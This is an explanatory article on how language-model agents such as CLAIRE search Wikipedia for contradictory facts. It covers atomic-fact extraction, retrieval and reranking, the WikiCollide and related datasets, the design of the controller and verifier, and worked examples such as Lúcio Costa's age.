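# Checking claims across Wikipedia with language-model agents: how they search, where they fail and how people review their findings

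## Background: claims, search and language-model agents

Volunteers write and revise Wikipedia article by article, and no single editor oversees the whole, so two articles can contradict each other. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can help find these contradictions. The model starts from a statement in one article, searches the other articles for anything that conflicts with it, and passes its findings to a person, who decides whether the conflict is real.

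*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contradictions to outdated information, editors' unfamiliarity with related articles, and human error. An editor who corrects a date in one article may not know that four others still give the old one. A single page can also contain contradictions. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Wikipedia's text on the Indian film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala, where a table listed one award as debut director for *Kick* (2014) while the prose credited him with several.

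Nobody can catch all this by reading. Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, count around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words in English alone, which would take one person about 38 years to read. Checking every article against every other would take some 24 trillion comparisons. The text also keeps changing. Wikipedia received 5.7 edits per second in 2024, nearly 40% of them from approved bots. Meanwhile, fewer people are joining to help. According to an opinion piece in The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, new registrations fell 36% between 2016 and 2025, to 202,000 a month, while the volume of edits rose 37%.

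A reader who opens one article usually gets no hint that another disagrees. The eight experienced editors in a study by Semnani and colleagues described looking for such conflicts by following links, running keyword searches, reading talk pages (where editors discuss an article) and checking references. They found this slow and tiring, and one said that part of the difficulty was finding articles with overlapping information at all. The researchers also had the impression from their preliminary studies that people judge fairly well whether two passages conflict but struggle to find the second passage.

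### Atomic facts

Most sentences contain too much information to check for contradictions as a single claim. In biographies written by ChatGPT, Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore scored atomic facts instead of whole sentences. An atomic fact is a short, self-contained statement that carries one piece of information and can be checked separately.

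Wikipedia's article on the Brazilian architect Oscar Niemeyer, as it stood in November 2024, has a useful example. One sentence relates how in 1936 the education minister, Gustavo Capanema, appointed the 29-year-old Lúcio Costa to design a new ministry building in Rio de Janeiro. It splits into at least five facts:

- Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936.
- Gustavo Capanema was education minister in 1936.
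- Capanema appointed Costa to design the headquarters of the Ministry of Education and Health.
- The appointment dates from 1936.
- The site of the new headquarters was Rio de Janeiro.

The first claim, about Costa's age, is doubtful. The Wikipedia article on Costa gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which makes him 34 for most of 1936. A single verdict on the whole sentence would not separate the doubtful age from the claims about the minister, the building and the city.

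To split articles this way, Semnani and colleagues instructed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to list only what a passage contains or directly implies. Each fact has to make sense alone, so "he was 29" is not acceptable. Even a well-formed fact can lose needed context when separated from its passage. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) gives the example "unemployment is rising", which nobody can check without knowing the place and the period. The original passage therefore stays attached to the fact, and "claim" below means the atomic fact under investigation together with that passage.

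### Supports, refutes, not enough information

Evidence can support a claim, refute it, or leave it open. Researchers label the last case "not enough information". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, used one example of each to instruct a language model:

- *Supports.* The claim is that the actor Nikolaj Coster-Waldau worked with the Fox Broadcasting Company. His article mentions a part in a 2009 Fox television film.
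- *Refutes.* The claim is that the series *Stranger Things* takes place in Bloomington, Indiana. Its article has the fictional town of Hawkins.
- *Not enough information.* The claim is that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. The retrieved text confirms the position but not the year.

The third label describes the evidence, and leaves open whether the claim is true. Another page may well have the year.

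The verdicts are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, advised annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence describes her as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. By the same standard, the *Stranger Things* verdict becomes less certain, since the article says only that the series is set "primarily" in Hawkins.

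FEVER is a set of 185,445 claims for training and testing systems that check statements against Wikipedia. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences in the introductions of popular articles, often altering them, for example by negating a statement or swapping one name for another. Other annotators then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". For supported and refuted claims, they also marked the sentences that justify the label.

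AVeriTeC uses real claims instead of invented ones. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had already examined. The evidence comes from the web and is written as questions and answers. A fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", covers claims on which sources disagree and technically true claims that mislead by omission. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), Schlichtkrull and colleagues also released about 1,000 web articles per claim so that a system can search for evidence without the live web.

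The human labels in both datasets are somewhat noisy. Agreement between annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.68 for FEVER and 0.50 for AVeriTeC. FEVER is also an imperfect guide to real contradictions, because annotators created many of its refuted claims by altering true sentences. Wikipedia editors who disagree by accident produce subtler conflicts, such as the one over Costa's age.

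### How a system finds a passage

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard formula, gives rare words more weight than common ones, gives each repetition of a word less weight than the one before, and adjusts for passage length. It works well for names and numbers but poorly when the passage and the query use different words for the same thing, such as "physician" and "doctor".

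Embedding search avoids that problem. A model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system converts the query in the same way and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. This method finds paraphrases, but it can miss the differences that make two passages contradict each other, such as 1904 in one and 1905 in the other.

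Since the two methods miss different things, many systems run both and merge the rankings. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a study of where automated fact-checkers lose correct answers, uses reciprocal-rank fusion. A passage scores 1/(60 + r) for each ranking in which it appears, where r is its position counted from zero, and the system adds the scores. This favours passages that both methods find. A passage in fortieth place on both lists scores 2/99, or about 0.020, while a passage at the top of one list and absent from the other scores 1/60, or about 0.017.

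The last refinement is reranking, which reorders the search results more carefully. Embedding search processes the query and each passage separately, which makes it fast enough for millions of passages. A reranker processes them together, which is slower but captures more of how they relate, so systems apply it only to a shortlist. In the experiments by Pavlíček and colleagues, a search returns at most 40 candidates, and at most eight passages go on to the final judgement.

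Semnani and colleagues measured how much reranking helps their system detect contradictions. They used 477 Wikipedia facts that people had labelled as contradicted or not, and calculated how often the system scored a randomly chosen contradicted fact higher than a randomly chosen uncontradicted one (guessing would give 50%). The figure was 80.9% with reranking and 78.1% without it, a modest gain measured in a single run.

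All of these methods depend on the query. *Show Me the Work* (2025) points out that standard search engines are designed to find relevant passages, which are not necessarily useful for reaching a verdict. If the query is "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936", any passage about his work in 1936 looks like a good match, but the passage that refutes the claim gives his birth date and contains neither 29 nor 1936. "When was Lúcio Costa born?" would be a much better query, but that question is not in the claim.

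### From a pipeline to an agent

The older design for automated fact-checking is a pipeline. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides it into finding a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence and predicting a verdict, which can be accompanied by a written justification. In the simplest pipeline, each stage runs once and passes its output to the next.

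The first system for FEVER followed this plan. It fetched the Wikipedia pages whose wording was closest to the claim's, picked out the most similar sentences, and gave them to a classifier. It labelled 50.9% of the claims correctly, against about 33% for guessing. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence for every "supported" or "refuted" label, the figure fell to 31.9%. Picking the sentences was the hardest part.

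Some claims are structured so that a single search is unlikely to find all the evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues give the invented example "the founder of Acme was born in France." Checking it takes three passages, one that names the founder (Mira), one that gives her birthplace (Alder), and one that places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the country with the claim. A person would look up the founder first and only then know what to search for next.

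In a language-model agent, the model generally writes an operation, such as a search query, and ordinary software carries it out. The software then adds the result to the text that the model processes before writing the next operation. The best-known version of this pattern is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each round of ReAct has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is a plain-language note about what is known and what is missing. It changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text and influences later steps. The action is an operation from a fixed list, and the observation is its result.

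The researchers deliberately gave the model only three crude actions for using Wikipedia. One fetched the first five sentences of a named article, another found the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, and the third ended the investigation with an answer. The researchers also wrote a few demonstrations by hand for the model to imitate, including one for the claim about "Beautiful". In that demonstration, the first search uses only the song's title, and it fails and returns a list of similar titles. The next thought is to look up the Christina Aguilera song from that list. The opening of that article does not mention the chart, so the next action is to look up "Billboard Hot 100" on the page, which turns up the peak position without a year. The last thought is that the year is missing, and the investigation ends with "not enough information".

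The 2022 version of ReAct was a weak fact-checker. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, it reached 60.9% accuracy on FEVER. The same model scored 58.9% when it acted without writing thoughts and 56.3% when it reasoned without searching, while the best system trained specifically for such tasks scored 89.5%. Yao and colleagues also sorted a sample of failures on a separate question-answering test. In 23% of them the search had returned nothing useful, and in 47% the reasoning went wrong, which includes cases where the model kept repeating the same step. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the loop is still in use.

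An agent makes several decisions during the investigation that a pipeline fixes in advance. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses what to retrieve and when, and stops once the evidence seems sufficient. The agent in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has up to eight rounds to choose among web search, two scholarly search engines and a tool that runs code. But each round requires at least one more model call, and a poor early choice can misdirect the rest of the investigation.

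In 2025, Semnani and colleagues at Stanford University presented CLAIRE (Corpus-Level Assistant for Inconsistency Recognition), which applies the ReAct loop to contradictions within Wikipedia. Given a claim, CLAIRE searches the rest of English Wikipedia for information that contradicts it, and can also clarify confusing names and unfamiliar terms. Ordinary fact verification may stop at the first supporting passage because it assumes the collection is consistent. CLAIRE is instructed to keep searching after it finds support, because a third article may still contradict the claim. It presents its evidence with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely a contradiction is, and leaves the decision to a person. The researchers built it into a browser extension for Wikipedia's editors and readers, and used it to assemble WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts with human labels. Their main results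 come from GPT-4o and therefore reflect the abilities of a 2024 model.

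## What counts as a contradiction within Wikipedia

A system that searches for contradictions needs a rule for when it has found one. Semnani and colleagues state theirs as a formula. Let C be a collection of documents and f an atomic fact from one of them. The fact is inconsistent if some set of documents E in C refutes it:

CLID(C, f) = True if there is a set E ⊆ C such that E refutes f; otherwise False.

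CLID stands for corpus-level inconsistency detection, where a corpus is a collection of documents. "Refutes" means the same as in fact verification. In the experiments, C is English Wikipedia as of 1 November 2024, including its tables and infoboxes (the summary boxes at the top of many articles). Using a single snapshot keeps an ordinary update from looking like a contradiction, because C never contains both the old and new versions of an article's population figure, for example.

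E is a set because refuting a claim sometimes takes two pages. The article on Egyptian hieroglyphs dates the first decipherable sentence in Egyptian to the 28th century BC. According to the article on writing, that sentence is on a seal impression from the tomb of Seth-Peribsen and dates from the 28th or 27th century BC. A list of early written languages dates the seal impression to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century. The article on writing leaves the century open, and the list does not link the seal impression to the first decipherable sentence, so both are needed to contradict the claim.

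E may also include the article that f came from, so a contradiction within a single article counts. CLAIRE searches only the other articles, so it can miss a fact that is contradicted only in its own article.

### Why "consistent" means "none found"

One refuting passage is enough to answer True, but False is a claim about every set of documents in C, and nobody can check all of those sets for each fact.

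Annotators reviewed an average of 21 passages for each WikiCollide fact they labelled consistent. A search had selected these passages as relevant, so this is a much better check than reading 21 passages at random, but it cannot reveal a conflict on a page that the search missed. Semnani and colleagues therefore describe the 624 "consistent" labels only as strong verification. They treat the 331 "inconsistent" labels as a gold standard because each comes with a contradicting passage. If a system tested on the dataset finds a real contradiction that the annotators overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm.

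The formula also has no third answer. If the evidence about a fact is inconclusive, or if no other page mentions the subject, the result is False. A fact labeled "consistent" may therefore have no support anywhere else in Wikipedia.

### Support, contradiction, sources and truth

FEVEROUS is a 2021 successor to FEVER whose claims draw on Wikipedia's tables as well as its text. One of its claims is that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515. An ordinary fact-checker searches Wikipedia, finds a passage with the date 1515, returns "supports" and stops. But a table in the article "Duke of Châtellerault" dates the title to 1492, 23 years too early. If the search had found the table first, the checker could have returned "refutes". Semnani and colleagues found that 7.3% of the FEVEROUS claims labelled as supported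 could likewise get either verdict, depending on the evidence used.

*At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, Bayer's review of the research for The Signpost, points out that the "table" is an infobox and that nobody had corrected it by the time of writing. It still gives 1492, the year of François's birth, so an editor may have put his birth date in the field for the title's creation. The article's opening paragraph gives 1515, so the page also contradicts itself.

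The case is useful for separating four questions that people often run together:

- *Does some passage support the claim?* Yes. The prose of the article gives 1515.
- *Does any passage contradict it?* Yes. The infobox gives 1492. This is the question that CLAIRE investigates.
- *Does the cited source support it?* The article cites a 19th-century dictionary of the French nobility. Somebody has to open the dictionary to find out, and searching more of Wikipedia will not help.
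- *Is the claim true?* Almost certainly. François was only made a viscount in 1514, so a dukedom dating from 1492 makes little sense.

Whether a claim is true, whether it is consistent with the rest of Wikipedia and whether its source supports it are separate questions. The claim about 1515 is true but inconsistent, because the formula does not take into account which side is wrong. A false claim can be consistent if every article repeats the same mistake, or if only one article covers the subject. A source can support a claim and still be wrong. This is why Semnani and colleagues describe inconsistencies as errors that editors must correct by going back to the original sources. A contradiction shows an editor where to look, but a majority of Wikipedia articles on one side is weak evidence for that side, since editors may have copied from one another.

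### Seven types of inconsistency

Semnani and colleagues sorted the 331 inconsistent facts in WikiCollide into seven types.

| Type | Share | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 54.7% | Quantities, measurements or percentages. The figures differ by one unit in 23.0% of all cases and by more in 31.7% |
| Logical | 17.5% | Statements that cannot both hold. The conflict is direct in 14.8% of all cases and needs some inference in 2.7% |
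| Definition | 10.6% | Meanings or interpretations of the same term |
| Temporal | 7.9% | Dates, durations or the order of events |
| Named entity | 6.0% | The identity of a person, organisation or place |
| Categorical | 2.1% | The class to which something belongs |
| Spatial | 1.2% | Locations and other geographical information |

The boundaries between categories are loose. The claim about the first Egyptian sentence concerns a date, but the researchers classify it as an off-by-one numerical error, with a century as the unit. They note that many off-by-one errors involve dates or years, so the share of conflicts that involve time is well above the 7.9% classified as temporal. Lúcio Costa's age also counts as numerical, even though finding the error requires an inference from his date of birth.

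The shares are also only a rough guide to Wikipedia as a whole. As Bayer notes, the facts come from a list of about 50,000 important articles, and the researchers deliberately favoured facts that were likely to be inconsistent. They used a small model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each fact with search results, and dropped the facts for which it found no conflict. A weak model detects a difference between two numbers more easily than a conflict that depends on several steps of reasoning, so the 2.7% for indirect logical contradictions is probably too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

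### Rounding and notation

The hard part of applying the formula is deciding what counts as "refutes". Wikipedia's article on the New York City Subway converted the 5-cent fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 dollars, while the article on the city's transit fares gave $1.70. The pair is labeled "not enough information" in WikiCollide's published examples because the $2 may be rounded to the nearest dollar. The subway article now uses 2025 dollars and still gives $2, which fits with rounding.

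Such cases depend on how people usually round numbers, not on the size of the gap. Two dollars is about 18% more than $1.70, and Costa's real age, 34, is about 17% more than the 29 in the Niemeyer article, yet the age claim is labeled "inconsistent". People often round prices to the dollar but don't round ages to the nearest five years.

Semnani and colleagues describe another ambiguous case, in which a population is 4.8 million in the claim and 5 million in the evidence. The figures conflict if they must match exactly, but not if the second editor rounded to the nearest million, since "5 million" would then cover anything from 4.5 to 5.5 million. Readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the editor rounded it. Vague phrases such as "a few years" cause the same problem when another article gives an exact number. The researchers wrote guidelines for these cases and told the annotators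 to follow them closely. That should make the labels more uniform, but a team with a stricter rule on rounding would label some of the same facts differently.

Chemical formulas can differ because of notation conventions. The article on beryllium gives the formula of chrysoberyl, a gemstone, as Al₂BeO₄, and the mineral's own article gives BeAl₂O₄. Both have two aluminium atoms, one beryllium atom and four oxygen atoms. According to the explanation in WikiCollide, there is no contradiction because the first formula is in alphabetical order and the second is the standard form. In the same explanation, sodium nitrate, NaNO₃, is given as a formula that could not be rearranged into NNaO₃, because the nitrogen and oxygen belong together as a unit. But a purely alphabetical rule would produce NNaO₃. Whether two formulas conflict depends on whether they are supposed to list atoms or show how the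 atoms are grouped, which a program cannot determine by comparing only the characters.

If the Egyptian sentence is judged as leniently as the subway case, its "inconsistent" label looks debatable. The year 2690 BC is about ten years outside the 28th century BC, the list marks it as approximate, and the article on writing accepts either century, so one could call this a contradiction or an uncertain date. The choice of convention matters because off-by-one differences account for 23.0% of WikiCollide's inconsistencies. Many of these will be plain mistakes, such as a wrong year for a well-documented event, but a more tolerant rule would probably relabel some as consistent.

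### What a fact loses outside its sentence

Two statements conflict only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in organisations' policy documents, builds this into its definition. Two rules contradict each other if some situation falls under both and no single course of action satisfies both. A leave policy for a university's faculty does not conflict with a stricter one for temporary staff, because the two never apply to the same employee.

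Splitting text into atomic facts can remove the conditions under which they are true. The sentence about Costa's appointment implies that Gustavo Capanema was Brazil's education minister in 1936. Without the year, the fact becomes "Gustavo Capanema was education minister", which seems to contradict any page that names someone else in the post, even in a different year. Semnani and colleagues list such missing dates among the causes of CLAIRE's false alarms.

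The construction of WikiCollide gives some idea of how often GPT-4o misstates facts when it splits up a passage. GPT-4o split 10,000 passages of at most 320 characters into 89,300 facts, about nine per passage. The filter for likely contradictions left 1,880, and annotators who compared each of these with its source paragraph kept only 955. A large share of apparent contradictions can therefore come from the splitting rather than from errors in Wikipedia. The error rate among all 89,300 facts is probably lower, because a distorted fact is more likely than an accurate one to clash with other articles and so pass the filter.

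CLAIRE guards against missing or distorted details mainly by attaching a passage and the article's title to each fact. Before scoring a claim, the verifier (the model call that judges the evidence) must use that context to restate the claim more specifically and correct any distortion from extraction. This works only if the missing detail is in the passage or the title, so a year given two paragraphs earlier would still be missing.

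A study by As Sami and colleagues measured how much context helps a search find contradictions, although it used policy documents and mostly contradictions that the researchers had written into the text themselves. A rule such as "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be about leave, overtime or purchasing, so the researchers had a language model add a sentence to each rule explaining what it covers and whom it applies to. In a university's regulations, this raised the share of planted contradictions for which a search returned a relevant rule in its top 20 results from 74% to 98%. In a local government's policies, the share rose only from 80% to 81%.

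Context made a more consistent difference when a model judged the pairs. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, wrongly confirmed 29 contradictions in the local government's policies when it had only the two rules, but only 5 when it also had the five rules before and after each one. With the added context, it found slightly fewer of the 100 planted contradictions, 76 instead of 81. Much of the improvement came from exceptions. Policies often state a general rule in one sentence and its exception in the next, and a model that receives only the first sentence cannot take the exception into account.

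### Collections built from editors' warnings

Before WikiCollide, researchers mostly found Wikipedia's contradictions through the warnings that editors leave on articles. In *WikiContradiction*, Hsu, Li and colleagues (2021) used the "self-contradictory" template, which marks an article that contradicts itself. They found 2,321 articles that had carried it in the revision histories of English Wikipedia up to March 2020. For the 1,105 articles with a later version without the template, they used the tagged version as an example of a contradiction and the later version as an example without one.

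One of the articles gave both Lakewood and Renton, two cities in Washington state, as the birthplace of the music producer Tyler Acord, which is a clear inconsistency under the formal definition. The article on Jacqueline Kennedy's pink Chanel suit is a much weaker example. It reported a long-running question over whether the suit was a genuine Chanel or a copy made in New York, and added that a number of sources thought it more than likely a copy. An article can describe a dispute, and say which side has more support, without contradicting itself. But a system that works with atomic facts could drop the words "a number of sources claimed" and be left with "the suit was a copy", which would contradict any passage that calls the suit a genuine Chanel.

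Hsu and colleagues expected the template to be reliable, since 87% of the people who added it had made more than 1,000 edits. They also expected it to miss many contradictions, because experienced editors have not reviewed every article. Examples labeled as having no contradiction may still contain one. An editor's removal of the template is decent evidence that someone fixed the reported problem, but it does not show that the rest of the article is free of conflicts.

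Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024), in *WikiContradict*, checked by hand the tags that editors add to warn of contradictions. They used three types of tag, two for conflicts within an article and one for conflicts between articles. Of the 261 tags they examined, only 130 were valid. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had already resolved many of the tagged problems, so many of the invalid tags were probably correct when added and never removed. A tag alone is therefore not enough to label a contradiction. Checking one took about half an hour on average, and longer when the editor had not explained the problem.

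Hou and colleagues wrote 253 test items from the valid tags. Each has two conflicting passages and a question whose answer depends on which passage one uses. In one item, three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse according to one passage, and two according to the other. The researchers call such conflicts explicit. The conflict is implicit in 36% of the items, meaning that it takes some reasoning to notice. For example, one passage about the sinking of the liner *Lusitania* gives the number of survivors, while the other gives 1,959 people aboard and 1,195 dead. The reader has to subtract to get 764 survivors and see that the figures disagree.

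That 36% is not directly comparable with the 2.7% of indirect logical contradictions in WikiCollide, because the two figures measure different things. The *Lusitania* conflict, for example, would probably count as numerical in WikiCollide. Hou and colleagues could also include only conflicts that an editor had noticed and tagged, while WikiCollide depends on what a search and a small model could detect, so neither method gives the true proportion of hidden contradictions.

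Unlike both earlier collections, WikiCollide starts from passages sampled whether or not anyone had complained about them. Semnani and colleagues searched the whole encyclopedia for conflicts, so the collection includes contradictions that nobody had reported. It also includes facts that people checked against other articles without finding a conflict, which WikiContradict lacks. A test needs such facts because otherwise a detector could get a perfect score by calling everything inconsistent.

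### Text, tables and databases

Some of Wikipedia's facts also exist in Wikidata, a sister project that stores them as a knowledge graph, which is a network of entities, such as films and actors, with labelled links between them. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) extends the search for contradictions to Wikidata. Its system, Kontrast, starts from 2,870 questions that already have answers from Wikipedia's tables, infoboxes and related text. A language model turns each question into a database query. The system then compares Wikidata's answer with Wikipedia's and classifies any difference.

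The classification separates real conflicts from differences in detail. For the film *Chariots of Fire*, the Wikipedia answer gives the release year as 1981, while Wikidata has six dates between March 1981 and May 1982 for different countries. Wikidata is more precise, but the answers are compatible. In other cases the Wikipedia table has more detail, for example a full cast where Wikidata returned a single actor. Another category covers changes over time. For the season finale of the television series *Designated Survivor*, the Wikipedia answer is 16 May 2018, the end of the second season, and Wikidata's is 7 June 2019, the end of the third. Adding the season number to the question removes the conflict. Finally, it is not a contradiction when Wikidata lacks an entity, link or property needed to express the answer.

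The remaining category, "different answer", covers values that seem incompatible. Wei and colleagues give the example of Dakar's elevation, which is 22 metres in Wikipedia and 10 in Wikidata, but they suggest that the figures may refer to different places in the city. As with the subway fare, one needs to know what each number measures before deciding whether they conflict.

When the largest of three models wrote the queries, the answers from Wikipedia and Wikidata matched in 38.6% of the cases analysed. Wikidata was more precise in 11.3% and Wikipedia in 9.4%, a change over time explained 2.0%, and the answers differed in 38.7%. Together, the cases that didn't match give an "inconsistent rate" of 61.4%. This rate greatly overstates how often the two sources contradict each other, because most of the differences in precision are compatible answers and the "different answer" group includes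 queries that asked Wikidata for the wrong thing. For example, when the question was about the most passing yards in a single NFL game, Wikipedia's answer was 554 yards, but the query to Wikidata returned Norm Van Brocklin, who holds the record. With the smallest model, the inconsistent rate rose to 68.4%, which also suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the queries.

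## The controller: how the agent chooses its next step

CLAIRE also depends on queries that a language model writes, but the model writes them one at a time and can build on the results of earlier ones, so one bad query need not ruin the investigation. The controller, which writes these queries, is a language-model call that receives the claim and a record of the investigation so far and returns the next action.

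### What CLAIRE's controller works from

Semnani and colleagues published the controller's prompt, the text that the model receives at every step. Three parts of it change: the claim, the passage it came from (with the article's title), and the actions taken so far. The model has no memory between calls, so later steps can't use anything missing from the record of actions.

The fixed part of the prompt instructs the agent to look for factual inconsistencies with the claim anywhere in Wikipedia except the claim's own article. It also states that contradictions may be subtle or indirect, and instructs the agent to keep searching after it finds support, as is necessary in the Châtellerault case.

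At each step, the model first writes down its thoughts about the information so far and then picks one of four actions:

- `search_wikipedia_outside_claim_article` takes a question and returns passages from other articles.
- `clarify_entity` takes a name with a short description and returns a report on people, organisations or events with similar names.
- `explain` takes a term or concept, such as the rules of a sport, and returns a short introduction to it.
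- `report_inconsistency` takes one short sentence describing the conflict and sends it to a person for review.

The search action calls for a question, which nudges the model away from simply pasting in the claim.

The list has no action for declaring a claim consistent. In ReAct, the model could end an investigation at any point by giving a verdict. CLAIRE's controller can report a conflict, but the prompt allows this only when the model is certain. Otherwise, as the prompt is written, it has to keep investigating until its steps run out. This fits the task, since no amount of searching proves that a claim has no contradiction, but consistent claims are likely to take the most steps.

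In the experiments, the controller had ten steps and each search returned 15 passages, so it could retrieve at most 150 passages. The actual number will usually be lower, because searches return some of the same passages and some steps go to other actions. Semnani and colleagues varied both limits. CLAIRE generally did better with more passages, but the differences stayed within 3%, so the exact budget does not seem critical.

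The agent searches an index of all the passages, tables and infoboxes in the Wikipedia snapshot. An embedding model, mGTE, first ranks the results, and RankGPT then reorders them by using a language model to judge their relevance. An index of prose alone would miss conflicts like the one over Châtellerault, where the wrong date, 1492, appears outside the prose.

### Why a separate verifier scores the claim

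CLAIRE's score comes from the verifier, a separate model call with its own prompt, not from the controller. The verifier receives the claim with its source passage, the retrieved documents, and any clarifications the controller requested. Its prompt has no field for the controller's thoughts, the order of the searches, or the sentence in which the controller reported a conflict.

Semnani and colleagues wanted a score because their preliminary tests showed that language models alone were not accurate enough at deciding whether a claim is inconsistent. A score between 0 and 1 lets people start with the most likely conflicts, whereas the controller's report is binary.

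Separating the controller from the verifier also limits how much the controller's errors affect the score. The controller is told to look for contradictions, so it may well report one where none exists. The verifier has more balanced instructions, which tell it to set aside irrelevant documents, consider several interpretations of the claim, and explain how confident it is. A false suspicion in the controller can still affect the score, but only through the documents and clarifications the controller requested because of it.

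The verifier may use the model-written clarifications to tell similar names apart, but not as evidence for or against the claim. Otherwise, it could mistake an error in a clarification for a contradiction within Wikipedia.

The drawback of this separation is that the verifier has to repeat any reasoning the controller has already done. If the controller calculates an age from a date of birth, the verifier receives the date but not the age.

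Pavlíček and colleagues use much the same division in their fact-checker. The controller's intermediate answers guide its next query, but the final judgement normally rests on source passages alone. Their limits are much tighter than CLAIRE's. The verifier receives an evidence packet of up to eight passages, with at most 2,400 characters from each and 16,000 in total.

Many agents have no such division. In the original ReAct, the same model searched Wikipedia and gave the verdict. *LifeMem* (2026), a system for reusing an agent's experience, still checks FEVER claims this way. Its agent has nearly the same three actions as ReAct's and can take at most four steps.

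### Lúcio Costa's age, step by step

The claim is "Lúcio Costa was 29 years old in 1936", from the article on Oscar Niemeyer. The trace below is constructed for illustration and is not a recording of CLAIRE, but its two Wikipedia passages are real and appear as evidence in WikiCollide.

| Step | Thought | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The claim gives an age in a particular year. A date of birth would settle it. | Search: "When was Lúcio Costa born?" | The article on Costa opens with his dates, 27 February 1902 to 13 June 1998. |
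| 2 | He was therefore 34 for most of 1936. But this could be another man with the same name. | Search: "Who designed the Ministry of Education and Health in Rio de Janeiro?" | The career section of the same article lists the ministry (1936–43) among his works, designed with Niemeyer and others. |
| 3 | It is the same architect, so the two articles disagree. | Report: "The article on Lúcio Costa gives his date of birth as 27 February 1902, which makes him 34 in 1936, not 29." | A person reviews the report. |

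The first step matters most, because it turns a claim about an age into a question about a date of birth.

Costa turned 34 on 27 February 1936, so he was 33 for the first eight weeks of the year. The claim doesn't give a month, but the month doesn't matter because he would have to have been born in 1906 or 1907 to be 29 at any time in 1936.

The second step guards against a false alarm, since the date of birth would be irrelevant if the Costa in the Niemeyer article were a different person. The controller could also have used `clarify_entity` here, but the building is enough to identify Costa because it appears in both articles.

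The verifier would then receive up to 30 passages from the two searches. None of them gives Costa's age in 1936, so the verifier would have to find the date of birth among them and calculate the age again.

A loop is not strictly necessary for this claim. The opening of Costa's article contains his full name, so a single search with the words of the claim could well return it among 15 or 20 passages. But if that search returned only passages about Costa's buildings, the loop would give the controller nine more steps to try something better.

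### Other controllers and the founder of Acme

The loop matters more when one passage supplies the name needed to find the next. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with their Acme example. To confirm that the company's founder was born in France, a system has to find that Mira founded Acme, that she was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France.

They compared four controllers against a single-pass search, which uses the claim as its only query and may find only some of the three passages.

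**The adaptive gate** starts with the same search, then prompts the model to decide whether the results are enough to judge the claim and, if not, to name the missing fact. If the search has found the first two passages, for example, the model can propose a query for the country Alder is in. Before running each query, the software checks it for excessive length, repetition and embedded instructions. It checks for instructions because retrieved text can contain wording that a model might treat as a command. The gate allows up to three rounds of search, and the model makes its decision after each of the first two.

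The gate works only if the model detects that evidence is missing. If the model treats Alder as a French town without checking, it will classify the evidence as sufficient, and the agent won't retrieve the third passage.

With **the question ledger**, the model writes up to three questions before any search, and the software searches for each. The model then marks which questions the passages answer and writes one follow-up query for each question still open. For Acme, the plan might be "Who founded Acme?", "Where was the founder born?" and "Is that place in France?" The model writes the third question before it knows the birthplace is Alder, so the first search for that question lacks the place's name. A follow-up query can name Alder if the first round has found the birthplace. If the first round finds only that Mira is the founder, the follow-up round may be used to find her birthplace,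 leaving no search for the country.

**The dependency controller** is designed for this kind of chain. It plans up to four steps and leaves gaps in the later questions for answers it does not have yet. After the search for "Who founded Acme?", the model must propose an answer and quote the sentence that supports it. The software checks the quotation against the source. If the quotation is accurate, the software puts "Mira" into the next question, "Where was Mira born?" The answer to that question, "Alder", goes into the third question. If an answer fails the check, the controller may rephrase the query but may not guess.

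In theory, this is the best match for the Acme claim. It can also fail in the most places, because the plan, every answer and every quotation must be in the right format. In practice, it was the least reliable of the four.

**The tool agent** lets the model choose each action. The model can run a keyword search, an embedding search or a combination of the two, read passages with the surrounding text, rerank what it has collected, or finish by naming the passages for the verifier. It has up to twelve controller calls, six searches and three rerankings per claim. For Acme, it might search for the founder, read the passage about Mira, search for her name, read about Alder, and so on. Three searches, three readings and a finish would take seven calls. The agent can send the verifier only passages it has read, so it can't pass on a search result just because the title looked promising.

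The verifier may not receive every passage the agent finds. With the gate and the ledger, the software reselects the evidence packet whenever new results arrive, comparing every candidate with the original claim. "Mira was born in Alder" mentions neither Acme nor France, so a passage more similar to the claim can replace it just as the last link arrives. The dependency controller avoids this by keeping the passages of an accepted chain together. It also gives the verifier the chain itself, which is an exception to the rule about intermediate answers.

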